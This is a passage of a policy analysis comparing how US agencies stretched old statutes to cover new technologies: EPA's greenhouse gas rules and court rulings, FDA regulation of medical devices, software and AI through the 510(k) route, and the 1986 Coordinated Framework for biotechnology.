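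The first Trump administration replaced the 2015 Clean Power Plan with the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which called for efficiency improvements at coal plants and, as RTO Insider's *EPA Finalizes CPP Replacement* reported, ruled out fuel switching. The D.C. Circuit struck that rule down in January 2021. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that EPA could not base limits on shifting generation between kinds of plant. By then the 2015 plan applied to no plant, and the power industry had already met the plan's overall 2030 target without being required to.

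In *West Virginia*, Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, which the Court had applied before but had never named in a majority opinion. Judges normally look for the most plausible reading of a statute. Under the doctrine, if an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance in circumstances that make it doubtful that Congress meant to grant it, a plausible reading is not enough, and the agency must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts saw such a claim because EPA had found the power in an old, little-used provision, which it had never applied this way, and because Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes.

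Apart from economic size, those signs are typical of any repurposing of old law. An existing agency that takes on a new technology will almost always be using an old provision in a new way, often while bills on the subject are stuck in Congress. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that such doctrines work as "get-out-of-text-free cards". Judges have a good deal of discretion in applying the doctrine, since nobody has fixed how large a question must be to count as major. In practice, it probably favours small steps, such as a lawsuit against one company, over general rules for an industry.

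*When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?* (Wallach, 2013) offers a different account of how courts treat old statutes. It compares *Massachusetts v. EPA* with the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under its existing law. The two rulings are hard to reconcile from the statutes' text alone, since both statutes had broad definitions. Wallach argues that judges tend to reject a new reading that would displace a working legislative process, and to accept one as a second-best substitute when they think Congress cannot act. Congress had legislated on tobacco several times, but on climate it had mostly funded research.

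*West Virginia* fits this account poorly. Congress was at least as deadlocked on climate in 2022 as in 2007, yet the majority treated its failure to pass a bill as evidence against EPA. Wallach did acknowledge that judges disagree about how much friction in Congress is tolerable, and his account may hold with that qualification. But then the outcome depends mostly on who the judges are. Only one of the five justices in the 2007 majority was still on the Court in June 2022, and he dissented. Three of the four dissenters from 2007 were in the 2022 majority.

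### *Loper Bright*: one best reading

In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishing companies objected to paying for the government observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*. Courts must now use their own judgment about whether an agency has stayed within its powers, rather than defer to the agency. The law firm Davis Polk considers this change central both to EPA's 2026 rule and to the challenges against it.

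Under the justices' ruling, Congress can still delegate discretion openly, for instance by telling an agency to do what is "appropriate". Judges can also still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if officials formed it when the statute was new and have held it ever since. But this does little to help an agency that applies an old statute to a new technology, because its reading is by definition late and often contradicts an earlier one.

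Before 2024, an agency needed only a reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so courts could uphold opposite readings from two administrations. The Supreme Court now says a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it. An agency that applies an old statute to something new, such as AI, can therefore win or lose that argument more or less for good. Rules that once swung between administrations could become closer to locked in, by a court rather than by the first agency to act. The result then depends a good deal on which case reaches the judges first.

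### The 2026 rescission

Under the second Trump administration, EPA withdrew the 2009 endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles in its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February. It gave two main reasons. EPA argued that section 202(a) is best read to cover only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that the major questions doctrine supports this reading. It also argued that regulating vehicles would be futile, because removing all of their emissions would change global temperature by less than the margin of error in measuring it.

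EPA's draft had also disputed the climate science, based on a report by a group of five scientists the Energy Department had convened. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had broken the law on open advisory committees in running the group, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline. The final rule does not rely on the scientific argument, and the omission suits the administration's larger aim. If a court accepted that EPA had changed its view of the science, the next administration could reverse that view, but a ruling that EPA never had the power would bind every later administration.

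The legal argument has a serious weakness. The Supreme Court decided in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act, based on the text and without deferring to EPA, which lost the case. EPA responds that the case settled the meaning of "air pollutant" and left the meaning of "air pollution" open. But the act defines effects on "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate, which is hard to reconcile with a statute limited to local exposure. The futility argument is stronger as policy than as law, since almost any single source of greenhouse gases is small on a global scale.

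Public health groups sued on the day the rule was published, and 24 states and a group of cities and counties followed in March. The case has moved slowly, partly because some of the challengers sought a delay. The Climate Litigation Database shows that in April they asked the D.C. Circuit to put off briefing until EPA had answered their requests to reconsider the rule. In mid-August there was still no schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate policy.

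On 14 September, EPA repealed most of the Biden administration's 2024 power plant rule, which would have required coal plants and some gas plants to capture part of their carbon dioxide. It also proposed to withdraw all the remaining greenhouse gas standards for the sector. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save $310 billion and that the withdrawal will directly save $370 million. The withdrawal is more about authority than cost. ABC7 New York's *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026) reported that it could stop future administrations from regulating these emissions and that EPA expected to finish it in 2027.

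If EPA gives up its power to regulate greenhouse gases, the companies that wanted this lose some protection from lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal nuisance suits against power companies over their carbon emissions because Congress had given the subject to EPA. Oil companies now make a related argument against a suit by Boulder, Colorado, which the Supreme Court was due to hear on 5 October 2026. The Justice Department supports them and calls EPA the country's primary regulator of these emissions. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggested in August that the administration was holding back the power plant rule to avoid contradicting itself in court. EPA nevertheless published its proposal three weeks before the scheduled hearing.

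### Why these rules kept changing

The FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services lasted as a legal classification. Congress adopted it in the 1996 act, and the Sixth Circuit was still applying it in 2025. A similar distinction might have emerged anyway, since the AT&T decree also contained one. Broadband can be regulated without it, however. A 2015 European Union regulation, still in force, requires anyone selling internet access to treat internet traffic equally, so no official there has to decide whether broadband is more like a telephone call or a database.

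Regulating greenhouse gases has had much less lasting effect. Congress never passed a general climate statute that could have carried over earlier rules, although it came fairly close in 2009, when the House approved a national cap on emissions by 219 votes to 212. The bill died in the Senate, where the threat that EPA would otherwise regulate on its own did not persuade enough senators to pass it. Europe had started trading emission permits in 2005 under a dedicated law, which governments have since tightened several times. This comparison only suggests that dedicated laws last longer, because European governments also agree more about climate and do not replace the whole leadership of their regulators after an election.

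Repurposing seems to produce instability when an agency's leaders can reverse a rule with a single decision and the two parties want opposite results. This was true of broadband and power plants, and until 2024 the courts accepted either result. How much people have invested in a rule also matters. Listeners and stations had invested money in Hoover's radio band. But a broadband provider can change how it treats traffic without rebuilding much, and no existing coal plant ever had to meet a federal carbon limit, so there was little to undo. Carmakers did design vehicles to meet EPA's standards, which lasted longest, although successive administrations loosened and tightened them before 2026.

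EPA first tried to restrict hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants among the six gases in the 2009 finding, under a section of the Clean Air Act that Congress had written to protect the ozone layer. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the section did not give EPA that much authority. American chemical companies had already invested in substitutes and wanted a predictable national market for them. In December 2020 Congress passed a dedicated statute, with support from both parties, for EPA to administer. The act sets a schedule for cutting production and use by 85 per cent by 2036, and because the schedule is in the statute, a new administrator cannot cancel it.

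## Medical devices: drug law, the 1976 amendments and software

Before 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used drug law to review some medical devices before they were sold. That year Congress passed a dedicated device statute, which still governs them. The FDA later repurposed this statute too, using it to regulate software although Congress had written it with physical products like catheters in mind.

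### Devices treated as drugs

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 covered both drugs and devices, but only drugs needed review before sale. A company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe and, from 1962, that it worked. With a device, the FDA had to wait until it was on the market, then go to court to seize it or stop its sale, and prove there that it was dangerous or falsely labelled. This was workable against quack machines, the main concern in 1938, but much less useful against faulty heart valves, which surgeons had already implanted by the time the FDA had a case.

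The act defined both drugs and devices as products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but a device took the form of an instrument, apparatus or contrivance. The FDA could therefore require review before sale by calling a product a drug, and the courts allowed it. In *AMP v. Gardner* (1968), a federal appeals court agreed that a disposable tool for tying off blood vessels with a nylon loop during surgery was a drug, partly because the FDA already treated surgical stitches as drugs. In *Bacto-Unidisk* (1969), the Supreme Court went further and held that a product that never touched the patient was a drug. The product was a paper disc soaked in antibiotic, which laboratories placed on bacteria grown from a patient's sample to see whether the antibiotic stopped them growing. The Court held that judges should read the act broadly to protect public health.

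The FDA used this power selectively, reviewing soft contact lenses as drugs but not most implants. Small differences could determine whether it reviewed a device. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that A.H. Robins sold from 1971, had copper in its plastic. The FDA treated contraceptive devices that worked partly through copper as drugs, but Robins maintained that the Shield's copper played no part in preventing pregnancy, so the device went on sale without review. About 2.2 million American women used it. Its tail string drew bacteria into the womb, and some women became infertile or died of infected miscarriages. Robins stopped selling it in June 1974 at the FDA's request, and lawsuits drove the company into bankruptcy in 1985.

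President Johnson had asked Congress for a device law in 1967. In 1970 a government committee led by the physician Theodore Cooper searched ten years of medical literature and found 731 deaths and about 10,000 injuries linked to devices. It recommended sorting devices by risk. The Dalkon Shield gave these proposals the public attention they had lacked, and Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in May 1976.

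Some of the FDA's earlier work carried over into the 1976 amendments. The agency had begun sorting devices by risk before the law required it. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes eighteen questions that the FDA published in 1975 for the expert panels doing the sorting. The amendments also automatically put every device that the FDA had been treating as a new drug into the highest risk class. Ordinary soft contact lenses therefore stayed in the same class as artificial heart valves until 1994, when the FDA moved them to a lower class after Congress told it to reconsider. A fresh classification would probably not have grouped the two together.

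### The 510(k) route

The amendments created three classes, which the Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* illustrates with everyday products. Class I holds low-risk items such as toothbrushes and scalpels, which mostly need only registration and general manufacturing and labelling rules. Class II includes powered wheelchairs and can carry extra requirements specific to the type of device. Class III covers products such as pacemakers, which need full approval based on clinical trials. Most devices that need FDA review avoid full approval by taking a route named after section 510(k) of the act:

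1. Any type of device on sale before 28 May 1976 could stay on sale. The FDA could demand evidence for the high-risk types later, but it had to issue a separate rule for each one.
2. A new type of device starts in Class III by default.
3. Its manufacturer can avoid full approval by notifying the FDA at least 90 days before selling it and showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate.
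4. Reviewers check that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
5. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device, which joins the predicate's class and can serve as a predicate for the next one.

The first step is grandfathering, and the third extends it to new products that imitate the older ones. Congress had a decent reason for the extension, since requiring trials only for new products would have left the market to the companies already selling in 1976.

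Reviewers compare each device only with its predicate, so small losses of accuracy can add up. Suppose that in 1975 doctors measured the width of the heart on a chest X-ray using a film viewer with a built-in ruler, with an average error of 2 millimetres. In 1995 a company offers a computer display with software that calculates the width after the doctor marks the edges of the heart. Its average error is 3 millimetres, but the FDA clears it because the intended use is the same and the reviewer considers one extra millimetre too small to matter. In 2020 another company offers software with a neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled X-rays to find the edges itself. Its error is 4 millimetres, one more than the 1995 display that the company names as its predicate, so the FDA clears that too.

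The 2020 software has twice the error of the 1975 viewer. It also may not work on patients unlike those it learned from, a concern that did not arise with a ruler. The error could equally have fallen at each step, and newer devices are often better. But the procedure does not require anyone to check the last device against the first.

Real chains can be much longer. Kim traces WRDensity, software that uses AI to assess breast density and that the FDA cleared in 2020, through its predicates back to 1991, where the agency's records stop. Several of those predicates did not use AI. A manufacturer can also combine predicates. DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip had six, and Kim points out that even together they did not cover everything the implant did. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many failed early. It was a metal-on-metal hip, a type already sold before 1976, and the FDA did not require full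 approval for such hips until 2016.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average 510(k) review at 20 hours, against 1,200 for full approval. Those figures came from a 1987 congressional hearing, so they are poor evidence of current review times. The Court held that a patient whose pacemaker wire had failed could sue under state law, because the FDA had found the wire equivalent to older ones without deciding that it was safe. In 2008 the Court blocked most such lawsuits over devices that had gone through full approval. Lawsuits therefore make up for some of the difference in review, but only after patients have been hurt.

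Kim calculates that about 750 of the roughly 950 devices the FDA authorised each quarter between 2016 and 2025 came through 510(k). These applications usually don't include a trial on patients, but Kim overstates the point by writing that the route has no testing requirements. The law lets reviewers ask for data when they need it to judge equivalence, and the Cato Institute, which wants lighter regulation, estimates that even the simplest software application costs a few hundred thousand dollars, including laboratory tests.

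### The advice to replace it

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the route, and the institute reported in July 2011. It found that clearance generally could not show a device to be safe and effective, because most of the original predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. It advised the FDA to design a replacement instead of trying to repair the route. The FDA's head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, said the same day that the agency did not want to eliminate the route. Congress renewed the FDA's device funding in 2012 and left the route in place.

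Workload is one reason 510(k) clearance survived. At 3,000 devices a year and 20 hours each, the reviews take 60,000 hours, or about 33 people working full time. Full approval reviews, at 1,200 hours each, would take 3.6 million hours and 2,000 people. A replacement would not have required full approval for every device, and the 20-hour figure is old, but the gap would still be large after generous corrections. The Institute of Medicine also did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe, because nobody had the data to tell, so there was no scandal behind its advice like the one that had moved Congress in 1976. Manufacturers also stood to lose the predicates for whole product lines.

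The European Union tried what the institute had in mind, and its experience suggests that grandfathering is hard to end even after a legislature decides to end it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required companies to have products already on the market recertified under stricter rules. The certifying bodies could not keep up, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

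This is path dependence in Pierson's sense, since each clearance adds a predicate and makes the route harder to abandon. It is less clearly lock-in, because the industry and the FDA both preferred to keep the route. The route also arose less from the FDA's use of drug law than from the delay in passing a statute. By 1976 thousands of devices were on sale, and Congress was not going to take them away from doctors while the FDA tested them. If Congress had acted in 1938, there would have been far fewer devices to grandfather.

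### A draft policy that lasted eighteen years

By the mid-1980s doctors were using a good deal of software, some of it on ordinary computers. The 1976 definition of a device listed instruments, machines and contrivances, but not programs. Vincent Brannigan, a University of Maryland professor, told a House hearing in 1986 that FDA staff treated software as "some kind of new bedpan". He accepted that software inside a device was part of it, but argued that a program that only advised a doctor was closer to an idea than a thing.

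The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, reached the American market in 1983 as the equivalent of older machines. It reused software from an earlier model but lacked the hardware safeguards that had prevented overdoses on that model. In software-related accidents between 1985 and 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

In September 1987 the FDA published a draft policy that treated some standalone medical software as a device, and it revised the draft in 1989. The policy mostly exempted programs if a competent person could step in before the output affected a patient. The FDA never finalized the draft, but officials and companies used it as a guide until the agency withdrew it in 2005. By then, personal computers had spread through hospitals and the web had arrived. The FDA later explained that software had become too varied and complex for the policy. The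 agency's one relevant binding rule from those years, a 1996 regulation, required manufacturers to validate the software in their devices but did not settle which programs counted as devices.

### What changed in 2016 and 2026

Congress gave a partial answer in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device, including administrative programs, tools that encourage a healthy lifestyle, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises health professionals. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out the four conditions for the last group:

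- The software does not analyse medical images, or patterns or signals from a test or sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about a patient's care.
- It explains the basis of each recommendation well enough that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition resembles the 1987 draft's exemption for software that left a competent person in charge. Lawmakers probably carried the idea over, although they could have reached it independently, since doctors are already responsible for their decisions.

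The FDA did not finish its guidance on these conditions until 2022, and it interpreted them strictly. A program counted as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation rather than a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA rejected a petition against the guidance in January 2025. A year later it loosened some of the positions it had defended, according to the National Law Review.

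The new guidance came out on 6 January 2026 without a request for public comment, and the agency reissued it on 29 January. The FDA still says that software giving a single recommendation fails the third condition, but it now promises not to enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In its examples, a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test needs no review, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours does. Covington's lawyers think the overall approach remains. Gonzalez and Newberger find it odd that the FDA did not reinterpret the condition instead, and note that a promise not to enforce is easy to withdraw.

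Such a promise is also hard to challenge in court. The companies it covers have no reason to sue, so the 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, which told judges to interpret statutes themselves, may matter less here than it does for EPA.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA regulates medical AI as software and therefore as a device. It updated its list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). The list had 1,614 entries that month, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of the 1,430 devices that the agency authorised from 1995 to 2025, of which 1,376 (96 per cent) came through 510(k). The FDA authorised fewer than two a year until 2014 and 331 in 2025.

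Kim thinks this is a category mistake. A reviewer can compare two catheters by their design, but two neural networks with the same design and training data can behave differently, so having the "same technological characteristics" as the first is weak evidence that the second is safe. Kim cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images were less accurate on data from outside the datasets used to develop them. Nearly half of AI devices fall into the five largest product categories, none of which imposes requirements specific to AI.

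The evidence on performance is the strongest part of this argument. Kim also emphasises that only 16 of 1,247 AI devices (1.3 per cent) were in Class III, against 22 per cent of all devices. That comparison is weaker, because three-quarters of AI devices are for radiology, where a doctor usually looks at the same image, and they are not implanted. Kim proposes stricter device rules, a new centre within the FDA, or regulating medical AI as a drug, as the agency did with the antibiotic disc.

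The FDA has tried to move away from reviewing software one product at a time. Cortez, in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, describes a pilot programme, begun in 2017, that would have certified trustworthy companies and let them release some software with little or no review. The agency closed it in 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation. That December, Congress made one narrow change, allowing manufacturers to get future updates to a device approved in advance. These efforts move scrutiny to the period after sale, but the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's power over companies peaks before a product reaches the market and drops considerably afterwards.

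General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside this system because a product is a device only if its maker intends a medical use. Millions of people ask them about their health anyway. The Cato Institute argues that this intent test discourages developers from improving their chatbots' medical answers, because the improvements could count as evidence of medical intent. It also notes that OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health, which connects to users' health records, to fit the exemption for wellness products.

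### Wu, Cortez and Brito

Tim Wu, a law professor who later advised the Biden White House on technology and competition policy, defends this sort of informality in *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011). He argues that when an industry is changing fast, an agency does better to warn companies what it might do than to make binding law. A rule based on poor information may last for decades, but if the agency does nothing, companies will set the industry's practices without public input. Warning letters, speeches and private meetings are quick, and the agency can later change its position. Wu thinks such methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled down.

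Nathan Cortez's reply, *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), uses the FDA's software policy as its main case. Cortez argues that an agency's tentative first position hardens into a weak default, which usually changes only after a tragedy or another large failure. Cortez would let agencies use threats only briefly before taking binding action, as the Federal Communications Commission did with the internet, though courts have since struck down the commission's main rules.

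In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Jerry Brito objects to threats at any stage. Brito argues that Wu offers a false choice, since an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use emergency rulemaking. Brito also argues that a threat would be pointless if companies could safely ignore it, and that if they can't, it is a command no court has reviewed. One example is the maker of Buckyballs, small magnets sold as a desk toy, which closed after pressure from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission was responding to a real hazard, since children had been swallowing the magnets, but Brito objects to its method.

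The FDA's record mostly supports Cortez. The software draft was meant to be provisional but lasted eighteen years, through the changes that Wu thought would favour a flexible instrument. The agency could have revised it at any time but did not do so after 1989. The record gives less support to Cortez's claim about disasters. The Dalkon Shield did lead to a statute, but the Therac-25 deaths came just before the FDA chose a non-binding draft, and no disaster prompted the changes of 2016 and 2026, which mostly loosened the rules at the industry's urging. Binding law can harden too, as with the 510(k) route, which has outlasted the software draft by decades.

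Brito's objection fits recent events better than it fits the 1980s, when the FDA used the draft mainly to tell companies what it would leave alone. In 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, saying that estimating a user's blood pressure was inherently a medical purpose. It abandoned that position in its wellness guidance of January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, add that when smaller firms asked the FDA for advice, it told them their products were devices, while large technology companies sold similar features unreviewed. Brito expects this sort of unequal treatment when officials act without fixed rules.

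Wu's argument is strongest for generative AI, where the facts are unsettled. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that used it. On 18 August the FDA published a discussion paper suggesting that such devices be tested somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in the clinic. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. This is the open inquiry that Brito recommends, and the FDA has not yet said whether it will lead to binding rules. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency's priorities for the 2027 financial year consist of more guidance.

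## Biotechnology: the 1986 decision to pass no new law

The FDA extended its device law to software piecemeal, without anyone formally deciding that existing law was enough. For biotechnology, the White House made that decision and published its reasons, which makes it the clearest test of whether an early choice to rely on existing agencies shapes what comes later.

By the early 1980s scientists could move a gene from one organism into another, and companies wanted to test the results outdoors and sell them. In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group to decide whether existing law was adequate. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the group's answer, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, on 26 June 1986. The group gave two main reasons against a new statute. Existing laws offered "more immediate regulatory protection and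 certainty for the industry", and a single statute looked impractical because engineered products ranged from vaccines to pesticides, which different agencies already regulated.

The officials also said openly that they did not want to hold back an infant industry. They expected the arrangement to change with experience and acknowledged that legislation might be needed later. They had international support too, since experts convened by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just reported "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on the new techniques.

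### The product and the process

Under the Coordinated Framework, regulators were supposed to judge a product by what it is and how people will use it, regardless of how it was made. The FDA wrote that it would not rely on "a priori assumptions about certain processes". The products went to three agencies, and each had to fit them into a category that Congress had written for something else. The table shows how this came to work.

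| Product | Agency | Law | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered crop | Agriculture Department | Federal Plant Pest Act, 1957 | Possible plant pest |
| Insecticide made inside a crop | EPA | Federal pesticide law, 1947 | Pesticide |
| Microbe for industrial use | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | New chemical |
| Food from an engineered crop | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Food, or food additive |
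| Engineered animal | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Carrier of a new animal drug |

The FDA's review of food from engineered crops is voluntary in practice. Companies consult the agency before selling a new variety, an approach the FDA reaffirmed in 2024. The Agriculture Department's review is compulsory, but it departed from the premise of the 1986 decision almost immediately.

The 1957 act let the department control insects, fungi and other organisms that damage plants, which did not clearly include crops such as maize. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) therefore wrote a rule in 1987 that covered a plant if its developer had used a plant pest to make it. This covered most engineered plants at the time because the usual method relied on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their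 cells. Engineers removed the tumour genes, put the gene they wanted in their place and let the bacterium deliver it. The finished crop was not diseased, but APHIS presumed that it posed a pest risk until the developer proved otherwise. Regulation therefore depended on how a plant was made, although under the Coordinated Framework the process was not supposed to matter.

In 1993 APHIS added a faster notification route for some field trials and let developers petition to have a plant released from the rules altogether. The old plant-pest category also limited what officials could consider on a petition. Once APHIS finds that a plant poses no greater pest risk than an ordinary one, the agency must release the plant. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied this to alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Organic farmers feared cross-pollination and others feared resistant weeds,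 but neither harm made the alfalfa a plant pest, so APHIS could not keep regulating it.

### A salmon that contains a drug

The AquAdvantage salmon began in Canada in 1989, when researchers injected DNA into the fertilised eggs of wild Atlantic salmon. The DNA combined a growth-hormone gene from the Chinook salmon with a switch from the ocean pout, a cold-water fish, that keeps the gene active all year. The fish reached market size in roughly half the usual time. By 1992 there was a breeding line.

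AquaBounty, the company developing the fish, then had to find out which agency would regulate it. The 1986 plan had listed the Agriculture Department as lead agency for engineered animals, with the FDA involved in food uses. In 1995 the company opened a file with the FDA as if it were developing a veterinary medicine, "well in advance of any clear regulatory paradigm", in the words of its former chief executive Ron Stotish in an abstract quoted by UC Davis. The FDA published its legal theory only in January 2009. Under the 1938 act, a drug is anything, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The added DNA makes the salmon grow faster, so the FDA concluded that the DNA was a drug.

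The company submitted its last required study in 2009, and the FDA presented the application to its veterinary advisers at a public meeting in September 2010. The FDA approved it on 19 November 2015. The FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) approves "a single copy" of the DNA at one named site in the genome of one line of sterile, all-female fish. If the company violates the record-keeping or other conditions, the DNA legally becomes an unsafe new animal drug.

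The process had taken twenty years from the first file and six from the last study. It is hard to say how much of that time was due to the drug category, because the FDA had no template for a food animal of this kind and many people would have objected to the fish whichever agency reviewed it. But the category did shape the review. The company had to show that the "drug" was safe for the fish and effective, meaning that the fish grew faster. The FDA considered ecologists' main worry, what would happen if the salmon escaped, under a general environmental law. In 2020 a federal judge found that the FDA had not examined that question properly, though he left the approval in place. The same judge had already upheld the FDA's power to treat the DNA as a drug.

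AquaBounty first sold the fish in the United States in 2021, after Congress had held up imports over labelling, and stopped farming fish in December 2024. The FDA used the same legal theory again in 2025 to approve pigs edited to resist a common virus.

### The grass that nobody reviewed

Scotts, a lawn-care company, developed two grasses that survive glyphosate. APHIS regulated the first, a creeping bentgrass for golf courses, because it contained some DNA from plant pests. The grass spread from trial fields in Oregon, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. APHIS stopped regulating the grass in January 2017.

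The second grass was a Kentucky bluegrass for lawns. Scotts used only DNA from plants that were not pests, and it inserted the DNA by firing coated metal particles into the cells instead of using a bacterium. In July 2011 APHIS replied that the bluegrass was outside its rules. The EPA regulates the weedkiller sprayed on lawns but not the grass, and the FDA had no role because the grass is not food, so the plant needed no federal review. The two grasses had the same trait and raised much the same concern about spreading, but the first spent more than a decade under regulation because a few pieces of its DNA came from plant pests.

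This gap widened as methods changed. Gene editing, especially with CRISPR, described in 2012, can alter a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign material behind. In 2016 APHIS told a Pennsylvania State University scientist that a CRISPR-edited mushroom, which browns more slowly, needed no review. The 1987 rule had hardly changed but covered a shrinking share of engineered plants, a pattern Hacker, Pierson and Thelen call drift.

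### Attempts to replace the 1987 trigger

APHIS knew about the problem early. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts that in 2000 Congress merged the older plant laws into the Plant Protection Act, which kept the plant-pest category and widened another, "noxious weed", to cover plants that harm farming, public health or the environment. The noxious-weed category would have covered a weedy grass however its makers had engineered it. APHIS announced in 2004 that it was considering using this category, and in 2005 the department's inspector general urged it to do so.

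APHIS then issued a proposal in 2008, which drew more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew it in 2015. A second proposal, in January 2017, would have used the noxious-weed power and exempted plants that breeders could have produced conventionally. It drew only 203 comments, but the agency withdrew it that November, saying the proposal might hinder innovation.

The White House was updating the Coordinated Framework in the same period and finished in January 2017. The update clarified which agency did what and came with a long-term strategy and an expert study of future products. It did not change the statutes, so it could not close a gap created by the statutes' own categories.

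The third attempt did become law, in May 2020. Under the new rule, APHIS exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced and judged the rest by their traits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), reviews took about 41 days on average. Consumer groups objected that most engineered plants would escape oversight because developers could decide for themselves that their plants were exempt. The rule also left out the noxious-weed power.

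On 2 December 2024 the federal court struck the rule down because APHIS had not explained its change of position. In 2017 the agency had written that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" under the existing approach, but in 2020 it said that approach worked well and did not mention its earlier view. The judge rejected the argument by farm and food-safety groups that the 2000 act required APHIS to regulate engineered plants as possible noxious weeds, because Congress had written that the agency "may" do so.

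APHIS then returned to its pre-2020 rules, including the "Am I Regulated?" inquiries that developers use to ask whether a plant is covered. The lawsuit probably brought more plants under review than the 2020 rule had, but it did not give the challengers what they had argued for. Like the 2020 rule, the restored rules do not use the noxious-weed power, and a company can still avoid review, as Scotts did, by not using pest DNA.

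### The commission's advice and the position in 2026

Congress has passed one dedicated law on part of the subject, a 2016 act requiring labels on bioengineered food. On safety, it has mostly asked for advice. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in a defence act, reported in April 2025 that regulation was too slow and too complicated. Its 2026 follow-up, *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, attributes these problems to laws that "predate biotechnology" and criticises reviews for often depending on how developers made a product.

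The commission's best example is a mosquito engineered to leave only non-biting male offspring. Its developer applied to the Agriculture Department for field trials in 2010. The application moved to the FDA in 2011 and later to the EPA, which oversaw trials from 2021 to 2024, but after fifteen years the mosquito still had no American approval. In 2017 the FDA had decided that such an insect is a pesticide if it is meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes and a drug if it is meant to prevent disease. Brazil took nine years to approve the mosquito. The old categories worked well enough for products that fit them. A virus-resistant papaya went from its first trial application in 1991 to approval by all three American agencies in 1997.

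Even so, the commission does not want to replace the Coordinated Framework. It reports that developers and others it consulted "overwhelmingly support" the product-based approach, and it proposes thirty changes within that approach. The main bill, which its congressional members introduced in April 2025, would layer a White House coordination office on top of the three agencies and their old statutes.

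The Agriculture Department has also moved cautiously. It planned an interim rule for 2026 with simpler procedures for low-risk plants and microbes, but had not published it by March. Mondaq's *USDA RFI Seeks Input on Regulatory Considerations* reports that on 15 May the department asked for ideas about alternative frameworks, though still under the "plant pest provisions" of the 2000 act. The department has also said it is considering a "more sweeping reform".

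Meanwhile, the 1993 petition route is back in use. On 28 August, APHIS deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). It had first asked for comments on that petition in 2020. In November, it announced a new petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

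### Europe's dedicated law

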